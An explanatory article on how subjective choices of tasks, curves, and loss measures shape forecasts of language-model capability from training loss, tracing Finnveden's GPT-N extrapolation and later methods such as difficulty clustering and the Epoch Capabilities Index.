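# How Subjective Choices Shape Forecasts of AI Capability from Training Loss

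## What a forecast from training loss assumes

Forecasting AI capability from training loss means estimating what a future language model will be able to do from how well it is likely to predict text. Training loss, the usual measure of a model's prediction error, falls fairly regularly as models grow and train on more text, so developers can often estimate it before they build a model. The abilities people care about, such as writing working software or passing a medical exam, don't improve as regularly. To predict them from loss, a forecaster has to choose tasks, score existing models on them, and draw a curve that links loss to score.

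Senior scientists at two of the leading AI companies reason from loss in this way. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), his counterpart at OpenAI, expects further transformative capabilities once the loss of OpenAI's models on one fixed evaluation text reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.7.

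### Loss and perplexity

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each point in a text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the tokens that actually come next receive higher probabilities. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to each actual next token, averaged over the whole text. A lower loss is better, and a model that always assigned the actual next token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

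Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 to the three tokens that actually come next in a sentence. Their negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and the average of these, 1.39, is the loss on those tokens. The logarithm penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A token to which the model had given a probability of one in a thousand would add 6.9 to the sum.

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. In the example it is 4, so the model was on average as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. Some writers report the logarithm of perplexity, which equals the loss. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) uses "log-perplexity" in this sense when analysing the losses of 13 models, which OpenAI measured on a fixed dataset from its own code.

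Strictly speaking, training loss is the loss on the text a model learns from, while forecasters want the loss on validation text, which developers keep out of training. The two can be nearly equal if the model sees each training token only once. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that the smoothed training loss is then an unbiased estimate of the loss on new text.

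A loss figure means little unless we know what text it was measured on. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their model, Chinchilla, on many collections of text and reported bits per byte, a version of loss that uses base-2 logarithms and divides by the length of the text in bytes. Chinchilla's figure was 0.337 on computer code from GitHub and 0.667 on ordinary web pages. So the 0.7 in Pachocki's forecast, which is for code, isn't comparable with the losses near 2 below, which are for a mixture of mostly web pages and books.

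### Predicting the loss

Hoffmann and colleagues wanted to know how best to divide a computing budget between a bigger model and more training text. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 to 500 billion training tokens, and fitted one formula to the final losses:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other five symbols are fitted constants. E, at 1.69, is the loss floor, the loss an ideal predictor would still have. Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the entropy, or unpredictability, of natural text, since a sentence can often continue in several reasonable ways. The term A/N^a, with A = 406.4 and a = 0.34, is the extra loss from a model's limited size. The term B/D^b, with B = 410.7 and b = 0.28, is the extra loss from training for a limited time on a limited sample of text.

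Chinchilla itself had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. Those numbers give

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94,

or a perplexity of about 7. Now multiply both the parameters and the tokens by ten. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D operations, so this takes a hundred times as much of it. The two extra terms shrink to 0.038 and 0.086, and the loss comes to 1.81. A hundredfold increase in compute has halved the distance to the floor and lowered the loss by about 0.12. Nothing in the formula indicates whether 0.12 is a trivial improvement or an enormous one.

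The floor is also less certain than a figure with two decimals suggests, because it comes from extending the curve to infinitely large models. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted the formula to data recovered from a graph in the original paper and put the floor at about 1.82.

### From loss to a score

Scaling laws (fitted formulas like Chinchilla's) can help predict loss, but Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) observe in *The Direct Approach* that predicting when AI will reach "some subjective level of performance" also requires a way to interpret that loss. Forecasters usually use a second function, score = g(L), to convert loss L into a task score. They fit g to the losses and task scores of existing models, then apply it to the loss that the scaling law predicts for the future model.

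Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, carry out both steps. For the average error over a set of tasks they propose

Err(L) = ε − k · exp(−γL)

with three constants to fit. When the loss is very high the exponential term vanishes, so ε is the error rate of a hopeless model. The constants k and γ govern how far and how steeply the error falls as the loss improves.

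With the invented constants ε = 0.9, k = 2.8 and γ = 1, Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 corresponds to an error of 50%. The training run with a hundred times the compute has a loss of 1.81, which corresponds to an error of 44%. A model at the floor of 1.69 would still have an error of 38%, so the limit on text prediction implies a limit on task performance. Nobody measured this second limit, which follows from the form of g and the value of the floor in the first formula.

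The two-step method can work well when the extrapolation is moderate. Gadre and colleagues fitted the loss formula to five small models and the error formula to six, then predicted a 6.9-billion-parameter model's average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point. That model took about 20 times as much compute as the six fitted models together. However, all the models shared their training data, and errors on individual tasks were harder to predict. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed this and related work and found little consensus on how to approach the second step, whereas scaling laws for pretraining loss are well established.

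### Six premises

A forecast that runs all the way from planned compute to an expected score needs the following to hold:

1. The forecaster can predict the future model's loss.
2. Capability depends on loss alone, so that two models with the same loss have the same abilities.
3. The chosen tasks, and the way of scoring them, represent the capability in question.
4. The curve that fits existing models keeps its shape beyond them.
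5. The existing models are numerous and varied enough to fix the curve's constants.
6. The future model's training data stay comparable with the data behind the fit.

The assumption that loss is predictable has the best support. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes loss as falling "smoothly, monotonically, and predictably" with compute, data and parameters. But loss follows this pattern only among well-tuned models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters under many different settings, such as different learning rates. When they tried 4 settings at each size, no scaling law was visible, and with 16 they still could not estimate one reliably. A law emerged at 64 settings and became accurate at 256. The law may also be less accurate for very large models, since *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* cites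 recent evidence that their loss falls more slowly than the law implies.

By contrast, Cotra and Denain calculate that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen faster since early 2026, by about 0.156 a year compared with about 0.022 a year from 2022 until then. Under the Chinchilla formula, steady growth in parameters and data should bring ever smaller gains as loss approaches its floor. The acceleration therefore suggests that the inputs began to grow faster or that better methods changed the formula's constants. A forecaster who keeps the old constants will miss the effect of better methods. The shape of the graph may also be partly an artefact of measurement, a concern that the philosopher Toby Ord has raised. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) doubts this but grants that OpenAI had little held-out data.

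The claim that capability depends on loss alone is stronger than it may look. Lourie and colleagues (2026) call this the perplexity-capability correspondence, and cite work in which it held across changes in model size, architecture and even the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), provided the training data stayed the same. The claim therefore requires comparable data, and it covers only pretraining. As Kaplan notes, loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. Two models with the same pretraining loss can therefore end up with different abilities.

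No experiment can establish that a set of tasks represents capability in general, because the right tasks depend on what the forecaster wants to know. Someone worried about automated research and someone planning a customer-service product could reasonably pick different tests and would get different curves from the same models.

The shape of the curve is partly an empirical question, but the evidence tends to come late. On some tasks, weak models show no progress and stronger ones improve abruptly. Lourie and colleagues, in a 2025 review, describe this as a structural break, in which the function that fits one part of the curve does not fit the rest. Forecasters would get no warning of the jump from the flat part, even if they measured it very carefully.

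Even with the right family of curves, a forecaster can't determine the constants from too few points. In the invented example, suppose the forecaster has only two models, with losses of 3.0 and 2.5 and errors of 76% and 67%. The curve with γ = 1 passes through both points, but so does one with γ = 2, ε = 0.81 and k = 21.2. At a loss of 1.94, the first curve gives an error of 50% and the second gives 37%. A third model would be enough to decide between them if scores fell exactly on a curve, but real scores scatter, so more models are needed.

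g describes models trained on a particular mixture of text. If a developer adds textbooks to the mixture, exam scores might rise a good deal while the loss on web pages hardly changes, and the old curve would then underestimate exam scores. Comparing models from different developers is even harder because, as thezvi observes, different tokenizers, datasets and training regimes give different perplexity scores.

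### Subjective choices and three kinds of error

A choice in such a forecast is subjective when the available data do not settle it. The forecaster may still have good arguments for the choice, and better data may settle it later. The choice of tasks is subjective in this sense, and the choice of the curve's shape often is too.

The choice of curve also affects a related kind of forecast, which extrapolates the length of task that AI models can complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth curves to METR's data and finds that they fit equally well but give different forecasts. For the date at which models could handle tasks that would take a person 125 years, a linear trajectory gives a 95% interval from June 2031 to October 2033, and a quadratic one gives July 2028 to March 2032. Each interval is calculated as if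 its curve were correct, so neither includes the uncertainty about which curve is correct.

Noise, the random scatter in measurements, is the easiest kind of error to deal with, because more measurement reduces it and standard statistical intervals describe it well. A model that would answer half of all possible questions correctly will usually score between 40% and 60% on a test of 100 questions, and between 49% and 51% on a test of 10,000.

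Training more models does not reduce the bias from selecting tasks. The successful prediction by Gadre and colleagues covered 17 tasks from a pool of 46, and they kept a task only if at least one model with 154 million parameters had scored ten percentage points above chance. The rule is sensible, because a task on which every small model guesses provides no trend to fit a curve to. But it means that their accuracy applies to tasks on which small models already show some progress. Testing a hundred more models on the same 17 tasks would not have shown how well the method predicts performance on the other 29.

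A forecaster may not notice that a curve has the wrong form while working within the fitted range. *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes* compares Chinchilla's formula with the 2020 scaling law of Jared Kaplan and colleagues, a pure power law with no floor. The two behave alike over a certain range of compute, but far enough beyond it, the loss predicted by the pure power law approaches zero while Chinchilla's levels off at 1.69. Hoffmann and colleagues found a milder case in their own results, where the best achievable loss, plotted against compute on logarithmic scales, bends slightly. Straight lines fitted to the smallest, middle and largest thirds of their points therefore give different predictions for bigger models. Extra measurements among the small models would have made the first of those lines more precise without correcting its slope.

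## One early forecast and how it fared, 2020 to 2023

Lukas Finnveden made an early forecast of this kind in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), a blog post about how much language models would improve if developers scaled them up. OpenAI had recently published test results for GPT-3, its largest language model, and for seven smaller versions. Finnveden plotted the scores against loss, fitted curves to them and extended the curves to models that nobody had built. Follow-ups in 2022 and 2023 found that newer models' average scores were close to the forecast, but several of the choices behind it were never properly tested.

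### Eight models, eleven categories

The scores came from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown and colleagues, 2020). Its eight models had between 125 million and 175 billion parameters, and all trained on 300 billion tokens. Finnveden used the "few-shot" scores, for which the prompt includes worked examples of the task, typically 10 to 100. Brown and colleagues sorted their benchmarks, or standard tests, into nine categories. Finnveden's graph has 11, with arithmetic, unscrambling words and SAT analogies shown separately.

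*Predictions for GPT-N* took the simpler approach of plotting the same eight models' scores against model size, and judged most of the trends by eye. But each model was trained on 300 billion tokens, which was far more text than the small models needed, according to the scaling law of the day, and barely enough for the largest. The small models were therefore unusually good for their size, so a trend against size would understate how much a bigger model gains when its training data grow too. Loss reflects both size and data, but using it assumes that two models with the same loss are equally capable, even if one is small and trained on a lot of text and the other is large and trained on little. Finnveden called this the crucial assumption and was happy to make it.

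To compare tests with different scales, Finnveden rescaled each score:

normalised score = (score − chance) / (maximum − chance)

Chance is the score from answering at random. Finnveden guessed the maximum, assuming it was about 5% above the human score where Brown and colleagues gave one. For translation, which has its own 100-point quality scale, Finnveden simply picked 55. If people score 90% on a four-option test and a model scores 60%, the maximum is 95% and the model's normalised score is (60 − 25) / (95 − 25), or 50%. With a maximum of 100%, it would be 47%.

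Finnveden then averaged the categories, giving each the same weight. OpenAI's own average had weighted every benchmark equally and showed a sharp acceleration at the largest model. Much of that acceleration came from arithmetic scores, which had risen suddenly and counted heavily because arithmetic had ten benchmarks, while the average category had about 4.5. With equal weight per category, the acceleration was much milder. Finnveden acknowledged that this method counts a single set of SAT analogies as much as SuperGLUE, a standard suite of eight language tests.

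### The straight line and the logistic curve

Scores in most categories rose at similar rates and in roughly straight lines when plotted against the logarithm of loss. Arithmetic and unscrambling were exceptions, because scores stayed flat among the small models and then rose rapidly. The third exception was ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another. Paid workers wrote its questions in three rounds, each time to fool a model trained on the earlier questions. Only the full-sized GPT-3 had started to do better on ANLI, so there was almost no improvement to fit a curve to.

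Finnveden expected scores to follow some kind of S-curve, but saw that noisy data can't show where such a curve will bend until there are plenty of points beyond the bend. So the post has two versions:

straight line: score = a − b · ln L

logistic: score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b · ln L)))

The logistic curve runs from 0 to 100% and is steepest at 50%, a midpoint that Finnveden assumed rather than estimated. The straight-line version leaves out all three exceptions, though they still count towards the average. The logistic version leaves out only ANLI.

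In an invented example, a category's normalised score rose from 40% to 50% with the last tenfold increase in compute. If each further tenfold increase lowers ln L by the same amount, the straight line reaches 90% after 4 more increases and 99% after 4.9, while the logistic curve takes 5.4 and 11.3. Finnveden thought the straight line would be too optimistic above 90% and that the logistic curve was the more sensible middle estimate, though more likely to be too pessimistic than too optimistic.

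Putting a price on these scores required a scaling law. Finnveden took one from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan and colleagues, 2020):

L = [(Nc/N)^(0.076/0.103) + Dc/D]^0.103

Here Nc is 6.4 × 10^13 and Dc is 1.8 × 10^13. Kaplan and colleagues also had a simpler law that predicts loss from compute alone, but they noticed that their laws contradict each other at large scale. Under the compute law, the amount of training text grows so slowly that loss eventually falls below what that amount of text should allow. They estimated that the laws cross near 10^12 parameters, give or take a factor of ten. Finnveden therefore used the formula above for larger models and assumed that they would be trained on each token once. If parameters and tokens are chosen to minimize loss for a given amount of compute, a tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 10%.

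Finnveden concluded that near-perfect scores would require at least 1,000 times as much compute, costing around $1 billion at 2020 prices. An increase of 100,000 to a million times, costing $100 billion to $1 trillion, would more likely than not be enough. Better methods might cut that cost tenfold, and cheaper hardware might lower it further to $1–10 billion within five to ten years. A summary in the Alignment Newsletter gives the corresponding model size as about 10^15 parameters.

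### PaLM in 2022

Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and 780 billion training tokens, took about eight times as much compute as GPT-3. In *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* (2022), Finnveden added PaLM's scores to the graph without refitting the logistic curves. Google hadn't published a comparable loss, so Finnveden inferred one from PaLM's size and data using the Kaplan law. The formula above gives a loss of about 1.52.

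PaLM scored above the curve for SuperGLUE and on trend in common-sense reasoning and reading comprehension. It scored below trend in three categories: general-knowledge questions, Winograd tasks (working out what a pronoun refers to), and cloze and completion tasks (supplying a missing word or choosing an ending). It also made large gains on ANLI, which had no curve for comparison. Finnveden plotted the gaps but did not quantify them.

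The average landed right on the trend, but Finnveden was wary of reading much into that because the weights were arbitrary. PaLM also came two years after GPT-3, and its developers reported improved methods, which should have lifted it above a trend based on scale alone. Given those improvements, PaLM's result looks slightly disappointing. One commenter also pointed out that Google had divided its compute between parameters and tokens much as Kaplan and colleagues recommended, so it was not very surprising that PaLM continued their trend.

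### Why the loss axis had to change

The month before, Hoffmann and colleagues had published the Chinchilla law, which undermined the horizontal axis of Finnveden's graph. Kaplan and colleagues had advised using a tenfold increase in compute to train a model with 5.5 times the parameters on only 1.8 times the tokens. The Chinchilla results favoured multiplying both by about 3.2.

Hoffmann and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which makes the adjustments to a model smaller as training goes on. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every model and taken some losses from partway through. A model halfway through a long schedule has a higher loss than one whose schedule was set to end at that point. Short training runs therefore looked less effective than they are, and making models larger looked like a better use of compute. *Agentic Large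 Language Models* describes the mistake as extrapolating from early training, before the models had converged.

The Chinchilla law meant that developers could reach a given level of performance with less compute than the axis in Finnveden's forecast showed. But other forecasters had assumed that human-level AI would need about as many parameters as the brain has synapses, and estimated the compute needed to train a model that large. The law raised those estimates because it calls for more text per parameter. When Finnveden reran a rough version of that calculation, the median compute requirement rose by a factor of about 300.

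To work out how much sooner the benchmark milestones would arrive, one commenter overlaid the two papers' graphs and estimated that 10^25 operations would now achieve what had previously required 10^27. Finnveden objected that this ignored the contradiction between Kaplan's laws, tried to do the calculation properly, and found that the two losses were "pretty incomparable".

At 10^15 parameters, with matching data, the Kaplan formula gives a loss of about 0.86, roughly half of Chinchilla's floor of 1.69. But the two papers used different text and different tokenizers, so the two figures may be consistent. Kaplan and colleagues expected a change of tokenizer to multiply every loss by a constant, and wrote that Nc and Dc therefore have no fundamental meaning.

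Finnveden was also puzzled because others had put ideal text prediction at about 0.7. A commenter explained that this figure is in bits per character, whereas 1.69 is in natural-log units per token. At roughly 4.3 characters per token, 1.69 is equivalent to 0.57 bits per character. The same commenter ran two tokenizers on web text and got 4.36 characters per token with GPT-3's and 4.18 with the type Chinchilla used. That difference alone would make loss per token differ by 4% between models that predict characters equally well. If tenfold compute lowers loss by only 10%, a 4% error in loss is equivalent to a factor of about 2.5 in compute.

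Finnveden (2023) eventually replaced the axis with reducible loss, the sum of the two terms that the Chinchilla formula adds to its floor. For PaLM, this is 0.23. The small GPT-3 models had trained on far more text than Kaplan's law recommended, probably with settings that made poor use of it, so the formula would predict a lower loss than they reached. Finnveden instead took each model's published loss, used Kaplan's laws to find the model that would reach it with the least compute, and put that model's size and data into the Chinchilla formula. Using the GPT-3 models' actual size and data would change the equivalent compute by a factor of about 4 for the smallest models and 1.6 for GPT-3 itself. Finnveden's method assumes that the two research groups were equally good at training models when they followed Kaplan's recipe.

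Later work has also cast doubt on the new axis. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that when the Chinchilla formula is used to predict the losses of larger models from smaller ones, its errors grow as the gap in compute widens. The recommended model size isn't settled either. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports that, for the same compute budget, Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives 40 billion parameters on one collection of web text, while another of their methods gives 73 billion on a different collection.

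### PaLM 2 and GPT-4 in 2023

The same 2023 follow-up added two models whose makers had disclosed even less. Google's technical report, quoted in Willison's *PaLM 2*, says only that the largest PaLM 2 was much smaller than PaLM and used more training compute. Finnveden relied on leaked press figures of 340 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion tokens, and treated the model as equivalent to an efficient training run of between 3.9 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 operations. For GPT-4, the research group Epoch AI had estimated 2 × 10^25 operations, about 60 times GPT-3's compute.

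Google also reported PaLM 2's scores with one worked example in the prompt, so Finnveden redrew the curves using one-shot results. The number of examples can change a score a lot. GPT-3 scored 25.3% on one general-knowledge test with one example and 41.5% with many. PaLM 2 still showed the same pattern as PaLM, with SuperGLUE above trend, the same three categories below it, and the rest close to it. The low and high figures for PaLM 2's compute differed by a factor of 3.6. Its average was slightly above the curve using the low figure and slightly below it using the high one, so its distance from the trend was within the uncertainty about its compute.

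OpenAI had published GPT-4's results on only four of the more than 20 benchmarks. GPT-4 scored above its curve on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions, and below it on WinoGrande, another pronoun test, and DROP, which combines reading with arithmetic. It scored as expected on HellaSwag, a test of picking the most likely continuation of an everyday scene. Again the average was on trend, and Finnveden gave no figures for the gaps. Because GPT-4 benefited from newer methods and extra fine-tuning, Finnveden suspected that its scores were a little below where they should have been, but thought four nearly saturated tests were too noisy to conclude much from.

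### What the commenters disputed

The longest argument under the original post was about whether the benchmarks mattered. Finnveden had suggested that near-perfect scores would be more than enough to automate routine coding and many short tasks in customer service and personal assistance, though probably not most of the economy. A natural language processing researcher replied that jobs involve much more than mapping a question to an answer. A journalist decides what is news, cultivates sources and answers for mistakes, and a customer-service system has to work reliably with other software.

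The researcher also questioned what a human-level score means. On SuperGLUE, the model T5 had already roughly matched people after task-specific training, without having transformative effects. Human scores on such tests are often low because the questions are ambiguous and people disagree about the answers. Once a model matches those scores, the test can't distinguish better models from worse ones. The same problem weakens Finnveden's normalisation, which uses human scores to guess the maximum.

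Finnveden conceded that even a GPT-3 with a million times the compute would not be able to do a journalist's or a manager's job as well as a person. But error rates of 0.1% to 1% seemed tolerable to Finnveden for many tasks, and 90% on a benchmark might correspond to 99% in ordinary use, because test designers select difficult questions. The researcher disagreed, saying that designers mostly choose tests that are convenient and on which steady progress looks possible. Finnveden's best reply was more modest: anyone who learned that models would master dozens of such tests in 2022 instead of 2032 would change their expectations about AI, even if no single test resembled a job. That seems right, but it supports using the scores as a rough guide to the pace of progress, not as a measure of how useful a model that scores 90% would be to an employer.

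Other commenters questioned the curves. Finnveden had explained the sudden gains in arithmetic and unscrambling by saying that the tasks are narrow and become easy once a model learns the trick. One commenter attributed the gains to the tokenizer, which cuts numbers and words into irregular pieces, and predicted that much smaller models would improve smoothly if they saw individual digits and letters. If so, the jump came from how the text was encoded and is a poor guide to whether other tasks will show sudden gains. In 2023 another commenter recommended a "broken" scaling law, which lets the trend change partway. Finnveden found it plausible that early progress is a poor guide to how quickly scores approach the maximum, but thought the data too noisy to fit a separate trend to the last few points.

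### Which choices the later models tested

| Finnveden's choice | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Loss as the predictor of scores | No direct test, because Finnveden had to estimate the positions of all three later models |
| Kaplan's law for the cost of a given loss | Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments overturned it |
| Logistic curve, steepest at 50% | The average stayed on trend, with misses in both directions for single categories |
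| Few-shot scores | PaLM 2 required a switch to one-shot scores, and the pattern was similar |
| Guessed maximum scores | Little test, since they matter most near the top of the scale |
| Equal weight for each category | New models can't test this, because it depends on what the average is for |
| No curve for ANLI | PaLM improved greatly, but there was no forecast to compare |
| Benchmarks as a guide to useful work | Higher benchmark scores can't settle this |

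Even the support for the logistic curve is weaker than the average's three successes might suggest. In the invented category that had reached 50%, sixty times more compute takes the straight line to 68% and the logistic curve to about 67%, too close for GPT-4's score to distinguish them. Scores near the top of the scale are more informative. GPT-3 had already scored between 79% and 88% on three of the cloze and completion tests, and PaLM then scored below what even the logistic curve predicted for that category, which is evidence against a straight line there.

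The more dependable result is that the average was easier to predict than its parts. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* later found, in larger backtests, that overall performance was moderately predictable from compute and individual tasks were less so.

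## Which tasks stand for capability

The average of Finnveden's categories stayed on trend, although several individual categories did not. What that success shows about capability depends on which tasks went into the average. Later researchers have dealt with the choice of tasks by filtering them, grouping questions by difficulty, and combining dozens of benchmarks into one index, while one method uses no tasks at all.

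### Keeping the tasks that small models can do

Gadre and colleagues started from 46 tasks in LLM Foundry, an open-source collection of tests, and kept the 17 on which at least one of their 154-million-parameter models beat chance by ten percentage points.

This rule favours smooth curves. Suppose that scores on some task stay at chance until the loss falls to 2.5 and then climb. The rule drops the task if the 154-million-parameter models have losses around 3, but keeps it if their losses are already below 2.5, past most of the flat stretch. A simple curve fits the rising part of the trend well. But the rule tends to remove tasks that only larger models will learn, which may be the ones forecasters most want to know about.

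The bar is also easier to clear than it looks. Gadre and colleagues trained 24 models of that size, using eight training lengths on each of three datasets, and only one of them had to clear it. One of the 17 tasks, Novel Concepts, has just 32 questions and a chance score of 25%. A model that guesses would clear the bar on this task about 8% of the time, and at least one of 24 models guessing independently would clear it about 87% of the time. HellaSwag counts as two of the 17 tasks, once with worked examples in the prompt and once without.

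To see whether the selection explained their success, Gadre and colleagues repeated the forecast with other thresholds. Using all 46 tasks, they still predicted the average error of their 6.9-billion-parameter model to within 3% of its true value, so the result doesn't depend on those particular 17 tasks. But the average over all 46 is easier to predict, because it includes many tasks on which the error barely changes. For example, if the error on 17 tasks fell from 60% to 50% while the error on the other 29 stayed at 72%, the overall average would fall from 67.6% to 63.9%. A forecast of no change would then be only 6% off for all 46 tasks, but 20% off for the 17.

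### Six patterns

In their 2025 review, Lourie and colleagues sorted the same 46 tasks by how scores changed as loss fell. They judged 18 (39%) predictable, meaning that the scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. The other 28 fell into five irregular categories.

| Pattern | Scores as loss falls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | Improve along a smooth curve | ARC-Easy, the easier of ARC's two sets of science questions |
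| Inverse | Get worse | Invented: the prompt asks for a famous quotation with a new ending, and stronger models revert to the original more often |
| Nonmonotonic | Change direction | Commonsense QA |
| Noisy | Scatter widely around any trend | Invented: a test of 30 questions, where each answer moves the score by over three points |
| Trendless | Show no clear direction | MathQA, on which the models stay near chance |
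| Breakthrough | Stay flat, then rise steeply | CS algorithms, a set of short computer-science problems |

The Commonsense QA example comes from Lourie and colleagues. The table's entries for ARC-Easy, MathQA and CS algorithms are based on how Gadre and colleagues describe their graphs. Commonsense QA and CS algorithms are both among the 17 tasks in the main forecast, so the selection rule did not guarantee smooth curves even for the tasks it kept.

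The 39% figure depends on the models tested as well as the tasks. Most of the models had fewer than 500 million parameters, and the largest had 6.9 billion. A task can look trendless simply because models this small cannot do it.

How a task is tested also affects whether its results follow a trend. Lourie and colleagues compared these results with those of another group's models on ten tasks that both had used. Commonsense QA was nonmonotonic in the first set of results but followed a clean trend in the second, where the questions had more answer options. BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no reading questions, looked trendless in the second set because the models covered too narrow a range of losses. Lourie and colleagues also note that SIQA, a test of social reasoning among the 46, had a faulty answer key in a software version that Gadre and colleagues used for at least some of their experiments.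 An irregular curve may therefore reflect a badly built test or too narrow a range of models, and a forecaster should rule these out before concluding that the ability itself develops irregularly.

### What an average cancels and what it hides

Forecasts for single tasks can be badly wrong even when the forecast for the average is almost exactly right. For models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, Gadre and colleagues mispredicted the 6.9-billion-parameter model's error by 80% on HellaSwag and by 29% on ARC-Easy, but their prediction for the average over 17 tasks was off by only 0.14%. The average can be this accurate only if overpredictions on some tasks nearly cancel underpredictions on others.

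Some of this cancelling is legitimate. If each of 17 predictions has an independent random error of about 4 points, their average has an error of about 1 point. The quirks of individual tasks also average out, as long as they raise scores as often as they lower them. The 0.14% error was probably partly luck as well, since the corresponding error for another training dataset was 2.94%.

Averaging also smooths out sudden jumps that happen at different losses. Suppose there are 20 tasks, and models completely fail each one until their loss falls to a certain threshold, then completely pass it. If the thresholds are evenly spaced between losses of 3 and 2, the average rises by 5 percentage points for every 0.05 drop in loss. A forecaster could predict how many of the tasks a future model will pass without knowing which ones. But the trend lasts only as long as the collection contains tasks that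 models are about to start passing. Below a loss of 2, the average stays at 100%, whatever else the models learn to do.

Averaging across tasks doesn't cancel errors that all the tasks share. If the assumed curve levels off too early, it will underestimate performance on every task, and adding more tasks of the same kind won't help. The average also doesn't show which abilities improved. That may not matter to a developer choosing between two training recipes, but someone who wants to know when a model will be able to break into a company's network needs a forecast for that ability. A 20-point gain on it wouldn't change the average if another task lost 20 points.

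### Predicting the regular questions first

A benchmark can mix questions that behave very differently. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, therefore sort individual questions instead of whole tasks. Their method, Clustering-On-Difficulty, predicts scores from training compute, without using loss, but it has to solve the same problem of irregular tasks. It works as follows:

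1. Eight small models, with 122 million to 12 billion parameters, attempt every question about 100 times. Each question then has a list of eight success rates, ordered from the smallest model to the largest.
2. The researchers set aside questions that no small model ever answers correctly. An algorithm groups the rest so that questions in a group have similar lists, and leaves out those that fit no group.
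3. For each group, the researchers fit a curve that links the average score to compute. They discard groups whose curve barely rises or levels off too low.
4. They extend the remaining curves to the target model and combine the results into a score for the "predictable subset".
5. A second curve converts the subset score into a score for the whole benchmark.

The curve in the third step is

score = g + (1 − g) · exp(−a·C^(−b) − c)

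where C is compute, g is the score from guessing, a and b control how quickly scores rise, and c sets the ceiling. One curve of this kind describes a group better than it describes a whole benchmark, because averaging easy and difficult questions produces a different shape.

The last step matters much more for some benchmarks than for others. The predictable subset contained 94% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, but only 52% of those in BBH, a set of reasoning problems. Suppose a model is predicted to score 80% on the predictable part of BBH. Its total will be 56% if it scores 30% on the other questions, and about 70% if it scores 60% on them. The small models' results show no usable trend for choosing between these two totals.

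Xu and colleagues assume that the two kinds of question cover the same material and differ mainly in difficulty, so a model that scores higher on the subset should also score higher on the whole set. They fit a smooth curve to existing models' scores, requiring it to pass through 0% on both and 100% on both. They found similar curves for models with different designs and training data, so they used a large model from another developer as an extra point, or "anchor".

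The paper tests the method on a 70-billion-parameter model and eight benchmarks. Its abstract gives an average error of 1.36 percentage points, but the errors it lists for the eight benchmarks average 1.63, with a maximum of 2.38. Extrapolating each benchmark's overall score directly from compute gave an average error of 3.10 points, and extrapolating it through training loss gave 5.29.

Without an anchor, the average error rose to 3.96 points and the largest to 8.80, which is worse than direct extrapolation. One of the anchors was Qwen2-72B, a model of about the same size as the target. A developer catching up with its competitors can use such a model, but nobody can when forecasting a model stronger than any that exists, so 3.96 is the more relevant error for those forecasts.

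### One index for many benchmarks

Benchmarks go out of date quickly. Strong models all score near 100% on the old ones, and weak models all score near zero on the new ones. A capability index gets around this by estimating one number per model from whatever tests it has taken. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI publishes. It borrows from the theory of school exams, which has long had to compare students who sat different papers. The formula is

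score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability (no longer compute), and D and α are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The fit estimates all three together from overlapping results, without using compute or release date. Doing well on difficult benchmarks raises a model's estimated capability, and a benchmark is rated as more difficult when capable models do badly on it.

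Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the current index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. Its scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

An index still depends on which tests go into it. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated, and leaves out any that lack a score between 0 and 1. Epoch AI must also decide how to handle faulty questions. In the first version of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, 43% of those in the three easier tiers had errors. Epoch AI therefore treats 57% as a perfect score on those tiers, so a raw score of 50% counts as 88%.

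Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't fully describe a model. In their data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified than expected from the index, while several Claude models did worse than expected on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Adding more coding tests to the index would raise some companies' models relative to others.

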